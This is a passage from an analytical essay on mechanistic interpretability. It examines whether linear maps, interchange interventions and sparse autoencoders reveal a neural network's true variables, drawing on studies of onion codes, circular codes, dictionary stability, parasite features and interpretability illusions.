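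The account also implies that a network can't use this code if it never receives its own outputs. Networks of the same size trained without this feedback did learn something else. A linear probe recovered 89% of their sequences, and linear swaps of pairs succeeded 95% of the time, but the onion edit succeeded only 41%. The successful swaps also show that linear maps can work on a network this small, so their earlier failure probably wasn't due to a poor search.

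The evidence is weaker for the larger networks, where the onion edit and the linear swaps both work. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit, by giving each neuron its own scale, can imitate the effect of gates that close one after another. If so, the onion edit's 94% success rate on the largest network doesn't show that this network has an onion representation.

### Revising the family again

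In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) later revised the onion account by studying a similar network, a recurrent one that repeats English words one speech sound at a time. On the onion account, a sound should change the state in the same direction wherever it occurs in a word, and only the size of the change should shrink across positions. The size did shrink, but the direction also turned, so that at positions far apart the same sound pushed the state in nearly unrelated directions.

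They proposed a spiral, in which each sound's direction rotates steadily as its size decreases. When they edited one sound in a real word to produce a made-up word, the spiral edit succeeded 72.3% of the time and the onion edit 63.1%. Linear swaps never succeeded when each position had its own subspace, and succeeded 17.3% of the time when the subspaces covered two neighbouring positions.

The spiral has fewer adjustable parameters than the onion, so extra flexibility doesn't explain its better result. Adding rotation didn't always help. It raised accuracy from 64% to 72% when the scale could only shrink, but lowered it from 65% to 62% when Momeni and colleagues added it to the original onion formula. They tested only one trained network, so others may store words differently.

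It is also unclear whether large models use anything like this. Csordás and colleagues argue that they might, because language models also have to fit many features into relatively few numbers. In their task, storing every combination of symbol and position separately would take nearly 300 directions, while an onion takes only 30. But a transformer doesn't have to keep a whole sequence in one activation, so it has less need to store positions this way. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tested the idea on a group of attention heads that pass on information about position. The size of the heads' outputs was only weakly related to position, and the heads instead encoded position along a smooth curve in two dimensions.

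### Circles and helices

Geiger, Harding and Icard reported that there was no known case of a pretrained language model that realises a variable non-linearly. Whether that is still true depends partly on what "linear" means, because the best-known candidates are curves that lie inside linear subspaces.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counts circular and spiral codes as counterexamples to the strong form of that hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions. The circular codes represent days of the week and months of the year in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The spiral codes, which others call helices, represent the numbers in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and LLaMA3 8B. Sutter and colleagues also cite the weekday circle as a non-linear code, but Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the same finding as a linear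 feature with more than one dimension.

Both descriptions are reasonable. In an idealised weekday circle, day k sits at the point

(cos(360°·k/7), sin(360°·k/7)).

An interchange intervention that replaces both coordinates replaces the day, so linear maps pass the test as long as the variable gets two coordinates. A straight line can also separate any one day from the other six. But the days don't add like independent directions. The sum of the points for Monday and Wednesday is about 1.25 times the point for Tuesday, even though Monday and Wednesday together don't mean Tuesday.

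As Sutter and colleagues report, Olah and Jermyn argued in 2024 that linearity concerns how features add and scale, not how many dimensions they have. On that view, a weekday can be a two-dimensional feature with its own shape, as long as the network adds it to its other features. This clarification is sensible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. If any shape inside a subspace is allowed, a curved code counts against linearity only if it overlaps with the codes for other variables, as the layers of an onion do.

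A helix shows that the result also depends on which variable we ask about. Suppose a model places the number n at

(n/10, cos(36°·n), sin(36°·n)),

so that the first coordinate grows with n and the other two go round once every ten numbers. We can swap the last digit by replacing the second and third coordinates. But no linear reader can use those two coordinates to tell even numbers from odd ones. The five even digits and the five odd digits alternate around the circle, so the average of each group is at the centre. A straight line that separated the groups would have to put the centre on both sides. The circle is linear for "last digit" and non-linear for "even", unless the model also stores "even" somewhere else.

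Moving gradually from one point on the circle to another tests whether the model uses the curve between them, which swapping one point for the other does not. The midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where there is no day, whereas a path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares distances along such curved surfaces with changes in the model's output, and finds that they match. This is some evidence that the model uses the shape, even where a linear swap would have succeeded.

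Some candidates don't obviously fit a linear description. Sutter and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which non-linear probes recovered syntax from language models better than linear probes with the same number of parameters. Lee and colleagues list a code in GPT-2 Large for the word "an", which they call a centroid affinity representation and class as non-linear. But they stress that a probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds, and the statement by Geiger, Harding and Icard concerns causal variables. None of these examples clearly refutes that statement, although the evidence for curved codes in pretrained models is much stronger than it was when Csordás and colleagues published.

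### Two repairs for every failure

Either repair would have worked in both main cases, though the cases look like opposites. In Othello-GPT, a linear map reads "mine" and the current player, and an XNOR step turns them into the colour. If we count the XNOR step as part of the map, the model encodes colour non-linearly, as Li and colleagues reported. If we leave it out and change the variable to "mine", the encoding is linear. The total computation is the same, so we can't use accuracy alone to decide where to put the XNOR step.

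The onion in the three-symbol example also has a linear description. Its state consists of three numbers, one for each symbol, and we could take these as the variables. The number for A would be its total weight, which is 1.16 for the sequence A, B, A. Each variable then has its own coordinate, so even the identity map is enough to recover them. The algorithm becomes "output the symbol with the largest weight, subtract, and repeat". This describes the network correctly but leaves out the positions, which the researchers wanted to find.

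This kind of repair is always available, because if a network stores some function of a variable, we can rename that function as the variable, and the code becomes linear. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between them. One could call this a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for distance squared, and the second may be more natural because Newton's law uses the square. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

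Lee and colleagues make a similar complaint about the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis (that networks represent some features linearly). Whenever someone finds an exception, a defender can say that it wasn't one of those features. They propose stating the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the acceptable error before asking whether a representation is linear. By this standard, these experiments certainly test linearity. The claim that Othello-GPT encodes black and white linearly across all moves is definite, and it is false. But if we may choose the variables afterwards, the experiments don't test the general claim that networks encode their variables linearly.

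Astronomers faced a similar choice when planets strayed from their predicted orbits. In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted. Astronomers kept the laws and added an unknown planet, and observers then found Neptune close to the predicted place. When Mercury's orbit also came out wrong, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. The laws had to change instead, and general relativity gave the right orbit. Removing the original discrepancy did not by itself justify either repair. Neptune was a discovery because people could look for it independently of Uranus's orbit.

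"Mine" and "yours" have some support of this kind. The same relabelling works for every square, fits the rules of the game, and helps explain the heads that attend to alternate moves. It also encouraged Nanda and colleagues to look for other linear variables. They found one for whether the latest move had flipped a disc, and editing it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. The onion account also has independent support, from the gates and from what happened when the networks received no feedback. A variable defined only as "whatever this linear map reads" has no such support.

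These cases are a problem for the view that the map family is purely a matter of stipulation. If having a variable meant that a linear map could find it, the smallest GRUs would have no variable for any single position. Yet they repeat nine symbols in the right order, so something in their state has to determine each one. Csordás and colleagues rightly treated the failure of linear maps as a sign that they had missed something, whereas under that definition they would have had no reason to keep looking.

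The onion probe recovered 97% of the sequences because it matched how the network stores them, which nobody had chosen. An ordinary non-linear probe recovered only 4%, although it also departed from the linear convention. These results count against a reply a conventionalist could make, that the researchers only replaced an unhelpful convention with a better one.

This gives the realist only limited support, because the success of a linear map is weaker evidence than it is often taken to be. Researchers usually stop looking when a linear map works, so they rarely find out whether another family would have worked as well. In the GRUs with 512 or more numbers, both families worked. Lee and colleagues also point out that the theoretical arguments for linearity apply only to a network's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. Several of the non-linear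 codes in their survey come from the last layer, where the theory gives the most reason to expect linear ones.

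## Sparse dictionaries: whether sparsity picks out one set of variables

In the cases so far, researchers proposed a variable and then looked for it in the network. With a sparse autoencoder, they start with no hypothesis and let training produce a long list of candidate variables. If every training run produced the same list, this would be some evidence that the variables belong to the network, because nobody chose them.

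For an activation h, the encoder computes the list z, and the decoder computes the reconstruction ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m + b_dec

The function σ sets most of the values in z to zero. Each d is a direction of length 1 in the activation space, and the m directions together are the dictionary. An entry is one of these directions along with its value in z. Training lowers the loss

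‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second penalises large values. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values.

The analyst sets the number of entries m, the penalty λ (or k), and the random seed that determines the starting weights, none of which come from the network. The superposition hypothesis, the assumption behind sparse maps, is supposed to tie the result to the network. It holds that each activation is a sum of a few directions out of many.

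Unlike an alignment map, a dictionary is only approximately invertible and produces a longer list of numbers. An alignment map replaces 768 numbers with 768 others, but a dictionary might replace them with 16,384, and most lists of that length don't correspond to any activation. Researchers can still intervene by adding a multiple of d to the activation, a linear edit like the one for Othello-GPT.

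### Changing the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. They then paired entries across the two dictionaries to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

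Only 42% of entries were shared. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When nine dictionaries were trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared entries were still interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Larger dictionaries also overlapped less, though we would expect them to overlap more if they were approaching a complete list of the model's features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a list of the features the model uses.

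*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had already reported that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier work used smaller dictionaries and a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. They also found more overlap between seeds when they used the penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test with 96 seeds, using TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2. For each entry in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had an entry with a similarity of at least 0.7. They called an entry stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable. These figures depend on how the analyst enforces sparsity:

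| Method | Average active entries | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on values | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each entry) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The dictionaries in the last two rows reconstruct the activations equally well, but their stable shares differ by ten percentage points, so stability depends partly on the method. The penalty gives the most stable dictionary and the worst reconstruction.

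The unstable entries rarely reappeared individually, but together they covered nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations made from 100 known directions, of which 80 pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, whereas entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can rebuild points in a plane about equally well, and which set training finds depends on the seed. The toy network with two neurons was similarly ambiguous, because rotations by −15° and −20° both passed every swap.

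### Changing the size

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could be unique, complete and made of entries that don't divide further. They compared eight dictionaries, ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, for one layer of GPT-2. Their method, stitching, adds an entry from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the entry carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the two dictionaries overlap there, and the new entry has to replace old ones.

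Both kinds were common. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of those 657 was active on the phrase "make sure", and on text where it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose twice as much as the larger one's. A realist can accept this result, because a small dictionary can be incomplete without being wrong.

The overlapping entries are more of a problem. Researchers already knew that entries can split as a dictionary grows. For example, one entry for base64 text became three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But Leask and colleagues also found entries in larger dictionaries that resembled several entries in a smaller one, as if the larger dictionary had merged them.

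They illustrate why this happens with coloured shapes. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction of length 1, all perpendicular, and the network represents a blue square as "blue" plus "square". A dictionary with six entries can have one for each colour and each shape. A blue square then needs two active entries, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active entry, with a value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, so the larger one has the lower loss, but it has no entry for "blue", one of the two directions the network adds together.

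To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. It represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts identified the original direction from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

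This is good evidence that many large-dictionary entries have meaningful parts, but weaker evidence that the parts are more basic for the network. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and someone also had to choose its size and sparsity setting.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether its entries are easy to explain. One language model describes when an entry is active, and the score measures how well a model can judge new examples from that description. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether this score depends on the network having learned anything. They trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a control,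 they also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a word appeared, even if the word was repeated.

The control scored near chance, as it should. But on the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores. The gap was wider for small models.

Flexible alignment maps had also matched algorithms to random networks, but the maps themselves did most of the computation. A dictionary for a random network may instead describe structure that is present in the activations. If an activation is a sparse sum a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂) + …, which is still a sparse sum but with new directions. Sparse structure in the input words can therefore survive random weights. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation. The other is that random networks make their inputs sparser.

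In random models, the entries tended to be active on one or a few specific words, such as "papers" or "trainers", while in trained models, later layers had entries that covered many words, including one for economic development. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show whether dictionaries find anything extra in trained models.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network but randomised parts of the dictionary. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could move only slightly from those values, and in a third, the encoder stayed random instead. These partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73, compared with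 0.72. So neither a readable description nor a successful edit is much evidence that training has found the right directions.

### Using the entries without believing in them

One response is to keep using dictionaries but claim less for them. In 1980, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a view of science called constructive empiricism. He held that a good theory has to be right about everything observable, but that accepting it doesn't commit us to believing in the unobservable things it mentions. A physicist can use electrons in calculations and remain agnostic about whether they exist.

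A constructive empiricist about dictionaries would accept one if it rebuilds the activations well, if its descriptions predict when entries are active, and if changing an entry has the expected effect. None of this requires the entries to be the model's own variables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a similar position, citing van Fraassen, and treats explanations as models that help us predict, manipulate and control a system. (Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.)

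Steering a model along a dictionary entry's direction can change its behaviour strikingly even when it is unclear whether the entry is one of the model's variables. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers found a Golden Gate Bridge entry for the language model Claude in 2024 and steered the model along that direction. Claude then talked only about the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such an experiment shows that the direction can control behaviour. The direction may still mix several concepts, and other directions might work as well.

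The results on seed and size are no problem for this view. The six-entry and nine-entry dictionaries are compatible descriptions of the activations, so we can use whichever suits the task. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size this way.

Joshi and colleagues object to a wholly pragmatic approach. They argue that success on one set of tests is a reason to expect success elsewhere only if the tests rule out explanations that would fail elsewhere. A constructive empiricist can mostly accept this. Van Fraassen required a theory to fit all observable events, including those nobody has observed yet, so a dictionary that failed on new text would be inadequate.

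A bigger difficulty is that van Fraassen's agnosticism, like conventionalism about geometry, depends on a limit to what we can observe, and we face no such limit with neural networks. Even a complete record of the activations may not show whether "blue square" is one variable or two. If it doesn't, either there is no further fact, and agnosticism turns into conventionalism, or other evidence about the network could settle the question, and we should look for it.

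### What stability would prove

Realists can look for that evidence in the entries that reappear when the seed and dictionary size change. *Position* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title as Joshi and colleagues', calls in its subtitle for the field to prioritise consistent features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from several runs, built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear, and trained it briefly. The new dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

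Stability across seeds does rule out one kind of artefact, an entry that is an accident of the dictionary's starting weights. It also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which interpretability scores failed to do. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable entries collapsed in dictionaries trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, even though some of these dictionaries still had high interpretability scores.

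But all the seeds share the same loss, and a bias in the loss can produce the same wrong answer every time. In the example with coloured shapes, every seed might give the six separate entries at one dictionary size and the nine combinations at another. Each entry would be stable across seeds, but we still wouldn't know which list is correct.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes helps only if the definition of a match is strict enough. The cosine similarity between "blue" and "blue square" is 1/√2, about 0.707, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so "blue" counts as reappearing in the larger dictionary even though no entry there stands for blue alone. Raising the threshold would separate the two, but it also lowers the share of stable entries for every method that Gerasimov and colleagues tested.

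Stable entries may also be the wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each dictionary the right number of entries and the right sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which keeps the largest values across a batch of activations instead of within each one, recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Yet Gerasimov and colleagues had found that about 52% of entries were stable for each method on GPT-2. The comparison is rough because the data were different, but it suggests that stability may be weak evidence that a method finds the true directions.

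When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, even TopK recovered only 43% of the directions, and the other three methods recovered 7–9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. The superposition hypothesis was true by construction, so an analyst can correctly assume sparsity and still find the wrong variables.

Instability also doesn't show that a variable is absent. The 20 directions in the plane were real, but the dictionaries could recover only the plane. Something similar might happen with curved codes like those for weekdays and numbers, since a dictionary can cover a curve with straight directions in many ways. A dictionary may also be too small. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 words and word fragments. If a random GPT-2 mainly carries the identity of each one, a dictionary of 16,384 entries has to leave most of them out, and different seeds might leave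 out different ones. This could partly explain why its entries were so unstable. In such cases, a realist has better grounds for claiming to have discovered a subspace than any single entry in it.

Stability also doesn't show that the network uses an entry, but researchers can test this. Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions that left out some of the entries. Removing stable entries worsened the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio they chose because unstable entries are active less often. So the model depends on the information that stable entries carry. But removing an entry for "blue square" removes the colour and the shape together, and predictions could get worse whether the network uses the combination or each part separately.

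## Gender, verb number and the carried one: linear maps that join unrelated directions

Most of the false matches so far needed a map that could bend the activation space, and linear maps did better. But in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues argue that finding a variable with a linear map and confirming it with a swap isn't enough to count it as discovered. Four of them had also worked on the theorem about unrestricted maps, and here they describe a similar problem with maps that only rotate and stretch.

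### A neuron that nothing reads

Suppose a language model picks "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, and we add one neuron that records the subject's gender, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. The neuron has no outgoing weights, so the model behaves exactly as before.

Two numbers describe the relevant part of this layer, the gender g and the grammatical number n. Later layers read only n, and a positive n produces "is". Suppose that every sentence has a singular subject, with n = 0.5. A researcher proposes the absurd algorithm that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". To test it, the researcher rotates the activation by 45°,

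u = (g − n)/√2
w = (g + n)/√2,

and swaps u.

| | Base, "The man" | Source, "The woman" | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | −1.06 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| w | −0.35 | 1.06 | −0.35 |
| g | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| n | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Verb | is | is | are |

The verb turns plural, as the algorithm predicts, although the model never uses gender. The two subjects have different values of u only because they differ in gender. But writing a new u changes both g and n, and the later layers respond to the change in n.

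The opposite swap also gives the predicted answer: a feminine base with a masculine source ends at n = 1.5 and keeps "is". But swapping one feminine subject into another changes nothing, so the verb stays "is" where the algorithm predicts "are". No map could fix this, because the two activations are identical. As with the untrained Pythia models, we can reject the algorithm from the model's ordinary answers alone.

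### When a linear map can do this

*Parasite Features* defines two kinds of direction. Here, d(h) and s(h) denote how far an activation h lies along the first and second, respectively.

- A discriminative direction separates inputs by some feature. For some D > 0, d(h) is above D on every input with the feature and below −D on every input without it.
- A steering direction controls the output. For some S > 0, the model gives one answer whenever s(h) is above S and the other whenever s(h) is below −S.

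An alignment map can produce a match by using a discriminative direction to push activations along a steering direction. If the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, the match is called a parasite feature.

Swapping one coordinate of a linear map turns the base activation into

h′ = h_b + (r·h_s − r·h_b) w,

where r is the direction the map reads and w is the direction it writes. To build a parasite, let r be the discriminative direction, and choose w so that every unit of difference between source and base pushes the activation k units along the steering direction.

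If source and base differ in the feature, they are more than 2D apart, and the push has to carry the activation past the threshold from wherever it started. This works if 2Dk is at least M + S, where M is the largest |s(h)| on any input. If source and base agree on the feature, they are at most R apart, where R is the spread within a class, and the push must not cross a threshold. This works if kR is less than G, the smallest distance from any activation to a threshold. A suitable k exists whenever

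G / R > (M + S) / (2D),

provided the two directions aren't parallel. Each class has to be compact along the discriminative direction, compared with the gap between the classes and the room around the thresholds. Nothing in the condition requires the network to use the discriminative direction.

A rotation reads and writes along the same direction, so it can't amplify a small difference. If the gender neuron g took only the values ±0.1, no rotation could bring n below 0.4. A map with the coordinates g and 6g + n could do so, because swapping g while holding 6g + n fixed takes n from 0.5 to −0.7. A second theorem in the paper covers rotations, under stricter conditions that include D > M + S.

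According to both theorems, the algorithm is then an abstraction of the network. That conclusion also requires the network's ordinary answers to agree with the algorithm, because the toy model meets the stated conditions and still fails when both subjects are feminine. The proofs show that a swap within a class leaves the network's answer unchanged, which is correct only if that answer already agreed with the algorithm. The added assumption makes the theorems less relevant to absurd algorithms, but researchers usually propose algorithms that fit the network's ordinary answers.

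### Gender and carrying in real models

The researchers then looked for parasites in trained models, using two families of maps. The first contained only rotations. The second rotated the whole activation and then applied a linear map to two of the new coordinates, which added just one angle and two stretching factors. In both cases they swapped a single coordinate.

Their first task was the gender rule, in Pythia-1b. They fitted each map on 400 pairs of sentences such as "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter". In some pairs both sentences had the same gender, and for these they trained the map to change nothing, so they weren't fitting exactly the rule they stated. The maps with the extra linear step had strong effects across the layers, while rotations had weaker and less consistent effects.

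They repeated the task on two other models. In the best layer of Qwen2-1.5b, a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb by about 17 with the extra step and by about 8 without it. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations without the extra step did slightly better, multiplying the odds by about 13, compared with about 12 with it. The paper doesn't explain why. No rule of English links a subject's gender to the number of its verb, so the rotations in GPT-2 Medium presumably found parasites too.

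The second task was a more serious test because other researchers had proposed that models really use the variable. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. For example, if the base is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, the source has nothing to carry, so replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the base's answer to 81. Rotations could not align this variable with the model, but the maps with the extra linear step could.

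The researchers also trained the same kind of map to make a carry worth some other amount, from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version succeeded at least 96.6% of the time. Llama can't be using all of these rules, so the success of the version with 10 is poor evidence that Llama uses that rule, or that rotations were too restrictive.

They also moved test prompts to points across the plane of the two stretched coordinates and recorded how the output changed. In both tasks, the natural inputs formed two clusters along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other. Both clusters lay in a region where the output stayed the same, so moving a sum without a carry to where sums with a carry normally lie did not change its answer. But for ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, singular and plural subjects each lay inside the region for their own verb.

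Finally, they ablated the plane, removing it from the activation and letting the model continue with the rest. Llama's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes in ten trials left it at 99.12% ± 0.13. Llama adds almost as accurately without this plane, even though an edit inside it controls the answer. The plane may still contribute a little, since the drop is about two and a half times the ± figure.

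### The earlier argument about illusions

The idea of joining two directions goes back to a dispute from 2023. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The output does not depend on h1. The unit h2 is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0, so only h3 carries x to the output.

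With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping along the direction halfway between h1 and h2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is 5, the same as if we had swapped h3. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion because the swap creates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

They reported a real case in GPT-2 Small, on the indirect object identification task. Each transformer block contains a small network called an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. Distributed alignment search found a direction in one MLP whose swap removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name. But swapping the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened that preference. When they took out the part of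 the direction that the output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream, the running total that every block reads and adds to, passed a similar check: its effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that this check also rejects h3, the direction that was supposed to be genuine. Most of h3 lies in directions that the output weights map to zero. Swapping only the remaining part raises the output from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

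Their calculation leaves the remaining part shorter than length 1, whereas a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1. Correcting this changes the result, but it doesn't rescue the check:

| Direction | Output after the full swap | Ignored part removed | Ignored part removed, length restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Halfway between h1 and h2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

h3 does worse than the supposed illusion without the correction, but both pass with it because both leave the same direction, (0, 2, 1)/√5. So the check can't pick out h3 in this network.

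Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. The swap changes the output by +4 along the supposed illusion, by −4 along the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2, and by +4 along h3. Either +4 could count as the real signal, with the other cancelling the −4. Makelov and colleagues concede in a footnote that their distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units can exchange the two directions. They think real models are different, because such a rotation would have to mix numbers from separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on the boundaries between components to decide which directions are genuine.

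Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the swap in GPT-2's MLP changed the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They would call that a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components contribute to the prediction, so a swap in one of them that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it seldom changes the answer alone. That may be right, but few researchers would report a variable with a score of 4.2%. The parasites in Llama are more troubling because they score well.

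Parasites can also arise under weaker conditions than the earlier illusions. The network can use the discriminative direction for something else, as a model uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The steering direction doesn't have to be dormant either. Verb number, for example, varies naturally from one sentence to the next.

### Edits outside the normal range

The swap in the table for "The man" left the gender neuron at 0, a value no sentence produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Grant and colleagues, shows that edits that take activations somewhere they never normally go are hard to avoid, though it is natural to distrust them. If natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The researchers found this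 divergence with distributed alignment search, sparse autoencoders, and edits that add the average difference between two classes.

They call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In one of their examples, adding an average difference turns class B into class A only because it switches on a unit that neither class activates. They think that whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect later layers doesn't matter to a claim about the output, but it may matter to a claim about the layer in between. They also added a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones, but stress that this only lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways.

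Requiring swapped states to stay within the normal range wouldn't exclude every parasite. With the coordinates g and 0.5g + n, swapping g from "The woman" into "The man" gives g = 1 and n = −0.5, the same state that "The women" would produce. The opposite swap ends outside the normal range, at n = 1.5, but a researcher who checked only the successful changes to "are" would find nothing unusual.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well such checks work by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and Liu and Chen switched them off to see which edits had depended on them. On a task about gender, two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the successful edits that relied on a planted pathway, because those edits tended to be closer to natural activations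 than the other successful edits.

They did better with a test that looks further downstream. It holds every later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs that give the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test worked well when the pathway pushed single neurons out of range, but not reliably when only the combination of neurons was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. This result is reassuring about hidden pathways but provides little evidence about parasites, which can steer the model through a direction it normally uses.

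Any such check also needs cut-offs. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags an activation that lies more than 2 standard deviations from normal, and labels it pernicious if the edit has at least a tenth of the original effect. These defaults are sensible, but somebody chose them, and the second is low enough that nearly every successful edit that gets flagged will count as pernicious.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest comparing the effect of copying the learned part of an activation from the source with the effect of copying the whole activation. This comparison needs no distance cut-off or training. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying along a learned direction moved the model's judgement of a film review three times as far as copying the whole activation did. They prove that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so a part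 can exceed the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match a target effect instead of rewarding it for a larger one.

This comparison reveals the illusion in the gender example, because swapping u changes n by −1 and swapping w changes it by +1, so copying both leaves n unchanged. But it would miss the illusion in the three-unit network, where the learned direction and the whole activation both give 5. It can also cast doubt on a good direction. In GPT-2's residual stream, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole stream.

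### Can we define "unrelated" without knowing the variables?

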